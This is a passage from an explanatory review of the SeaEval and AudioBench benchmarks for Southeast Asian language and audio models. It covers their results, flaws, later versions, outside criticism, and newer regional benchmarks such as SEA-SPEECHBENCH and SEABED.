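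The results for voice are less clear. The cascade should fail here too, and its 53.4 for gender on VoxCeleb1 is close to chance. Emotion is a partial exception because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people often express it in words. But the cascade also came second on accent, which a transcript shouldn't reveal. It may have picked up clues from what the speakers said, or guessed a common answer such as the United States. In the results first published in June 2024, it came last on accent, with the equivalent of 24 points. The change could depend on whether the text-only model guesses or declines to answer. Either way, an AudioLLM that scores below 39 on this set has not shown that it can recognise accents.

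### Long recordings

The TED talks show the effect of length well because the short clips and the whole talks contain the same 2.6 hours of speech. The cascade's WER was only one point higher on the whole talks than on the clips, while those of Qwen-Audio-Chat and WavLLM were about 40 points higher. If a model could not take a long recording, the team cut the recording into pieces and joined the transcripts. Wang and colleagues think the AudioLLMs did badly because their developers had trained them on short clips and on less speech than Whisper, which left them poor at handling pieces cut off at unnatural points.

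Qwen2-Audio's poor results on long recordings probably have a simpler cause, a limit on how much sound the model took in at once. Its WER was only 6.4 on the short clips, but 95.4 on the whole talks (14 minutes on average), 98.7 on Earnings-21 (54 minutes) and 98.8 on Earnings-22 (58 minutes). The last three figures are almost exactly what a model would get by transcribing the first 40 seconds correctly and then stopping. If that is what happened, cutting the recordings into shorter pieces would have prevented most of the errors.

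### The prompt test

The wording of the request matters for AudioLLMs too. Wang and colleagues tested SALMONN and Qwen-Audio on three datasets, using three wordings of the request to transcribe. Qwen-Audio did about equally well with all three wordings. SALMONN matched Qwen-Audio on two of the datasets when the wording suited it, but "Decode the audio and give me the written transcriptions" made it write phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, instead of words. On the third dataset, CommonVoice, SALMONN often translated the speech into another language.

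AudioBench now uses at least 20 wordings for tasks that didn't already have varied prompts, such as transcription and emotion recognition. This helps explain why SALMONN's WER was 55.6 on the clean LibriSpeech recordings, which the other models transcribed accurately, but only 14.2 on GigaSpeech, where it was about as good as they were. It could evidently transcribe speech but often did something else. A model with a WER of 2 under half the wordings and 100 under the other half would average 51, even though no single transcript would have half its words wrong. Unlike SeaEval's median, AudioBench's score counts such failures, but it doesn't show whether a model failed to recognize the speech or to follow the prompt.

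### Figures to treat with caution

Some of the published numbers look wrong. Qwen2-Audio scores 49.30 for both emotion and gender on IEMOCAP, a set of recorded conversations between two people. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The gender figure is in line with the other models' figures, so if one is wrong, it is more likely the emotion figure.

All five models scored between 45 and 52 on IEMOCAP's gender test, a choice between male and female, so they did no better than guessing. Yet Qwen2-Audio scored 99.1 on the same task with VoxCeleb1. The IEMOCAP clips are shorter, at under five seconds on average, but that should be long enough to tell a speaker's gender. The most likely explanation is that many of the labels are wrong, perhaps because they belong to the other person in the conversation. If so, the IEMOCAP scores don't show how well the models recognize gender.

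Qwen-Audio-Chat also has the same score, 47.99, for questions and descriptions on AudioCaps. The June 2024 figures were equivalent to 48.2 for questions and 42.2 for descriptions, which suggests that the question score is right and the description score may be wrong. But the model's METEOR score for descriptions also rose, from 22.9 to 27.7, so the improvement could be real.

The emotion rankings changed more than any copying error could explain. In June 2024 the cascade led on both MELD sets. In the later version it was third of the same four models on MELD-Emotion, and WavLLM had gone from last to first on MELD-Sentiment. By then the team had introduced right-or-wrong grading for some tasks, which may partly explain the change. The order of the four models stayed the same on the three sets of questions about background sounds, so the finding that cascades miss these sounds is much more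 reliable than any emotion ranking.

The ACL Anthology hosts a second version of the paper by Wang and colleagues but gives no reason for the revision. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues updated a copy they had posted elsewhere and mentioned only a change to the acknowledgements, so the Anthology's revision may also be limited to that. The second version is still the safer source for exact scores.

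### Limits the team acknowledges

Wang and colleagues name three main limits: the original suite is only in English, it has no code-switching (changing languages within a conversation or sentence), and the grading of free-form answers is an unsolved problem. They don't claim that their judge solves it. The lack of other languages and code-switching is a large gap for a benchmark from Singapore, and the team has since begun to fill it.

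The third limit is that the suite measures how good the answers are but not how long they take. AudioLLMs tend to be large and slow, while a cascade runs two models one after the other, so it isn't obvious which would be faster. For a voice assistant, a delay of a few seconds could matter more than a few points on any of these tests. The suite also doesn't test conversations with follow-up questions or spoken replies.

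## Who uses the benchmarks and what has followed them

The best-documented users of SeaEval and AudioBench are their developers. In 2024 the I2R team used SeaEval to measure two training methods, one to make models more consistent across languages and one to teach them local customs. A\*STAR has also tested its MERaLiON audio models on AudioBench since the first one came out. Researchers elsewhere have used a dataset, criticised the software or only cited the paper.

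### Training models to be more consistent

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrossIn*, mixed languages within single training examples. A model might get a request in Chinese to explain what a "food desert" is, together with an answer in Spanish. The hope is that it learns to connect what it knows in one language with what it knows in another. The team took simple requests from Alpaca, a public collection, and had a translation program put them into Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese. They then drew the two languages of each example at random. They added these examples to Platypus, an English collection with harder tasks such as mathematics and code, and trained three small open models on the mixture. Two of them scored as follows on Cross-MMLU:

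| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Consistency | AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Platypus | 38.8 | 20.2 | 26.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Platypus and CrossIn | 41.0 | 42.3 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca in English | 36.2 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Platypus | 53.0 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Platypus and CrossIn | 52.0 | 33.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca in English | 51.2 | 42.3 | 46.3 |

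CrossIn raised Mistral's AC3 by 15 points, nearly all from better consistency, as accuracy rose by only two points. It made almost no difference for Llama 3, and plain English Alpaca gave a better AC3. The results were more encouraging on Cross-LogiQA, where Llama 3 gained about three points in both accuracy and consistency.

The third model, Google's Gemma-2B, shows that high consistency can be misleading. After training on Alpaca alone, it got 28 per cent of the Cross-LogiQA questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. Yet its consistency was 64 per cent, the highest of any model in the comparison, probably because it tended to pick the same letter.

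Lin and colleagues also thought SeaEval's parallel sets were too small to give stable results, so they built a larger one, Cross-XQuAD, with 1,190 questions about short texts in four languages. On this set, CrossIn raised Mistral's accuracy from 61 to 79 per cent and its consistency from 33 to 68. That is much better evidence that the method works, at least for a model that starts out weak. But ChatGPT-3.5 already scored 91 per cent on Cross-XQuAD in 2024, so the set is too easy to distinguish well between today's best models.

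### Teaching a model about Singapore

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CRAFT*, looked for cultural knowledge in a huge public collection of English text. Their method has four steps:

1. List at least 150 keywords for each region, such as "Merlion" and "National Day Parade" for Singapore.
2. Cut the text into short passages and keep those with at least two of a region's keywords. This left 35,000 passages for Singapore, 35,000 for the United States and 25,000 for the Philippines.
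3. Have a language model write a question about each passage and answer it from the passage.
4. Train Mistral-7B on 20,000 of these questions and answers for one region, mixed with 50,000 general ones.

The version trained on Singaporean material scored 68.3 per cent on SG-Eval, compared with 62.6 for a version trained only on the general examples. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 64.4. The gains for the other two regions were smaller, at 2.8 points on PH-Eval and 1.6 on US-Eval. The general training had lowered Mistral's score on PH-Eval, so the gain there over the original Mistral was only 0.6 points.

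The Singapore gain is about six questions out of 102, too few to be sure of. The version trained on American material also scored 65.3 on SG-Eval, so nearly half of the gain may have had nothing to do with Singapore. Still, each of the three versions did best on its own region's questions, which would happen about one time in 27 if the versions were equally good. The method probably taught the model a little about each place.

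### How the suites have grown

In July 2024, Wang and colleagues began work on SeaEval v2, which has more varied wordings of the instructions. The new code supports 31 datasets, including Cross-XQuAD and a "cleaned" SG-Eval, which suggests the team found faults in the original. The newest models it lists, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, date from mid-2024. The last known change to the results on MERaLiON's *SeaEval_Leaderboard* was around April 2025.

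AudioBench grew faster. Wang and colleagues added speech translation in August 2024, music in September and a large group of Singlish tests in January 2025. By March 2025 the suite had more than 50 datasets. The newest extended it beyond English, with conversations that switch between Chinese and English, and transcription in Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The program still scored Mandarin transcripts by word error rate, although written Chinese has no spaces between words. The team's to-do list included a switch to counting characters.

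The last known change to MERaLiON's *AudioBench-Leaderboard* was in April 2025. Around the start of June 2026, MERaLiON-Beta, an A\*STAR account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published a leaderboard for AudioBench-SEA v2, which covers 12 Southeast Asian languages.

### Use and criticism from outside

*In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from Shanghai, tests whether audio models can combine familiar skills in new ways. Only one of its 29 test tasks, CN-College-Listen, comes from AudioBench. The researchers chose it because a model has to tell the man's voice from the woman's as well as understand what they say.

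Wang and colleagues, who made the benchmark, name only two other outside users, the speech model Llama3-S and the testing toolkit lmms-eval. At some point after March 2025, the project's code page had 223 stars, which work like bookmarks, and nine forks, which are copies others can develop. Users had reported eight issues, four of them from Wang's own account.

Other papers only cite AudioBench, which shows that researchers know of the suite but not that they have run it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists it in a table of benchmarks as testing perception and reasoning but not interaction. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) includes it in its references.

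The most detailed criticism concerns speed. In *AU-Harness*, Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues (2025) timed six testing toolkits on 500 short emotion clips. AudioBench processed 0.34 clips a second, while their own toolkit processed 3.32. At those rates, 100,000 clips would take more than three days with AudioBench and about eight hours with theirs. The researchers were promoting a competing toolkit, and one of the others they tested was slower than AudioBench, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who tests many models. The complaint is about AudioBench's software, and the same questions would run faster in a better program.

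A more serious problem is that some audio questions can be answered without listening. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models correctly answered 49.8 per cent of the questions in MMAU, a popular audio benchmark, with the sound silenced. AudioBench has included a test set from MMAU since March 2025, so a score of 50 on that set is little evidence that a model can understand audio. Some of AudioBench's own questions, such as the one about a rattling noise, can also be answered without the sound.

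### Newer benchmarks for the region

The newer text benchmarks cover much of what SeaEval left out. SEA-HELM, from AI Singapore, includes safety tests. SeaExam, from researchers at Alibaba, uses questions from local school exams, and its companion SeaBench has open-ended conversations with follow-up questions.

The larger of two newer audio benchmarks is *SEA-SPEECHBENCH* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 97,194 samples in 11 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The team had posted an anonymous version in 2025. Most of its members worked at A\*STAR, and several had helped to build AudioBench. They write that recent benchmarks "universally overlook" Southeast Asian languages. That is a fair description of AudioBench's original paper, but not of the suite as it stood by March 2025.

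They also checked the judge against people, which the AudioBench team had not done. Native speakers graded samples of the models' answers to spoken questions, and the researchers compared their grades with those of three language models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed well with the humans, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for requests in English and 0.76 for those in the region's languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni was nearly as good in English, at 0.80, but fell to 0.37 in the other languages. The comparison didn't include Llama 3, AudioBench's original judge, so the quality of its grades remains unknown.

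Transcription is now good in the region's larger languages but not in all of them. The table gives word error rates in per cent, or character error rates for languages written without spaces.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | MERaLiON-2-10B | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Thai | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Malay | 11 | 17 | 13 | 29 |
| Vietnamese | 12 | 21 | 23 | 19 |
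| Khmer | 13 | 30 | 77 | 178 |
| Tamil | 27 | 41 | 38 | 44 |
| Burmese | 31 | 66 | 83 | 227 |

Most of the models did badly at recognising emotion. The best, Kimi-Audio, identified 37 per cent of emotions correctly when the request was in English, and no other model reached 25 per cent. Models were also poor at finding when someone said something in a recording. On clips of two to three minutes, the best score for overlap with the correct time span was about 5 out of 100. Many of them also did worse when the request was in a local language, most of all in Khmer, Tamil and Burmese.

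Low scores can be misleading. GPT-4o scored only 14.5 when asked whether two clips came from the same speaker, because it refused to answer 89.5 per cent of the questions. Every answer it did give was right. Liao and colleagues suspect that a privacy policy caused the refusals, in which case the score reflects OpenAI's rules more than the model's ability to compare voices.

These models were mostly from 2024 and 2025. SEABED, a benchmark from the data company Centific, has scores for newer models. It is smaller, with 5,404 questions on Indonesian, Thai and Malay speech, but harder, because Rajgarhia and colleagues designed the questions so that a transcript would not be enough to answer them. For one task, Indonesian speakers recorded sentences with two possible meanings, and the model has to work out from pauses and stress which one the speaker intended. The table's columns after the overall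 score show results for the multiple-choice versions of four of the six tasks.

| Model | Overall | Dialects and languages | Ambiguous sentences | Emotion | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.3 | 41.5 | 60.5 | 49.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 47.4 | 39.3 | 60.7 | 40.3 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6 | 37.5 | 47.6 | 30.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 50.5 |
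| MERaLiON-3-10B | 29.4 | 17.9 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 20.3 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio-7B | 17.5 | 10.6 | 26.8 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

To check that the sound mattered, the researchers gave models the correct transcript instead of the audio. On the ambiguous sentences, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 54.5 to 14.9 across both answer formats. On questions about Thai dialect speech, its score rose from 59 to 82, so the model could reason about what people had said but had trouble making out the words.

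Nobody has measured how well native speakers would do on SEABED, so it isn't clear how far below human level a score of 50 is. A Gemini model wrote the questions for two of the six tasks, which may have helped the Gemini models a little, but they led on the other tasks too.

### MERaLiON and the problem of testing one's own model

A\*STAR released its first audio model in December 2024. In *MERaLiON-AudioLLM*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined SEA-LION, AI Singapore's text model, with a version of Whisper that they had retrained on local speech, and trained the combination on 260,000 hours of audio. Its best AudioBench result was on sentences full of Singaporean names, foods and places, where its word error rate was 5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and 33 per cent for a Whisper cascade. The team expected to do well on this test because it had trained the model on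 other recordings from the same source, Singapore's National Speech Corpus. But the cascade did best on all eight sets of spoken questions, and the new model came last on MELD-Emotion.

In the original AudioBench paper, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 98.7 per cent on the company calls in Earnings-21, but He and colleagues report 19 per cent. Its gender and accent scores are the same in both papers, so both almost certainly tested the same model, and the difference must have come from how the team ran the test. A team testing its rivals' models can easily, without meaning to, get worse results than the models' developers would.

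MERaLiON-3 followed in 2026 and can handle recordings of up to five minutes. According to MERaLiON, the model improved on its predecessor in most areas of AudioBench. Its average word error rate fell from 14.9 to 13.3 per cent, and its score for questions about background sounds rose from 51 to 58. It did not improve at accent recognition, where an older and much smaller MERaLiON model scored nearly 19 points higher.

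The AudioBench table on MERaLiON-3's page compares it only with earlier MERaLiON models. To compare it with rivals, A\*STAR used a separate benchmark of its own, which it had not yet released. MERaLiON-3 came first on 31 of the 59 tests but had the best average in only one of the four areas, questions that combine what people say with how they say it. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly ahead on speakers' ages and spoken questions, and Qwen3-Omni led on gender. A\*STAR did much the same with a version of the model that also takes images and video. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (Zhang, 2026) introduced both that version and a new set of image and video tests.

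AudioBench's code, data and leaderboard are public, so anyone can repeat the tests. This openness and the team's willingness to publish results in which its own models lose are good answers to the suspicion that A\*STAR might misreport scores, but they don't address the choice of tests. Of the 63 test sets that the AudioBench code supports, 18 come from the National Speech Corpus, which was used to train MERaLiON. Rivals could train on it too, because its licence is open, but most have little reason to. An average over all 63 sets would therefore favour MERaLiON, so it is fairer to compare models one dataset at a time.

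Results from SEABED, a benchmark from outside A\*STAR, are much less favourable to MERaLiON-3, which trails Gemini 3.5 Flash by 21 points. SEABED's long conversations last seven to 23 minutes, well beyond what A\*STAR tested the model on, but most of the gap would remain without them, with MERaLiON-3 scoring about 30 and Gemini about 48. SEABED has no Singlish, which A\*STAR built the first MERaLiON model for, so MERaLiON may still be the better choice for transcribing Singaporean speech. The SEABED scores are the better guide for Indonesian, Thai or Malay.
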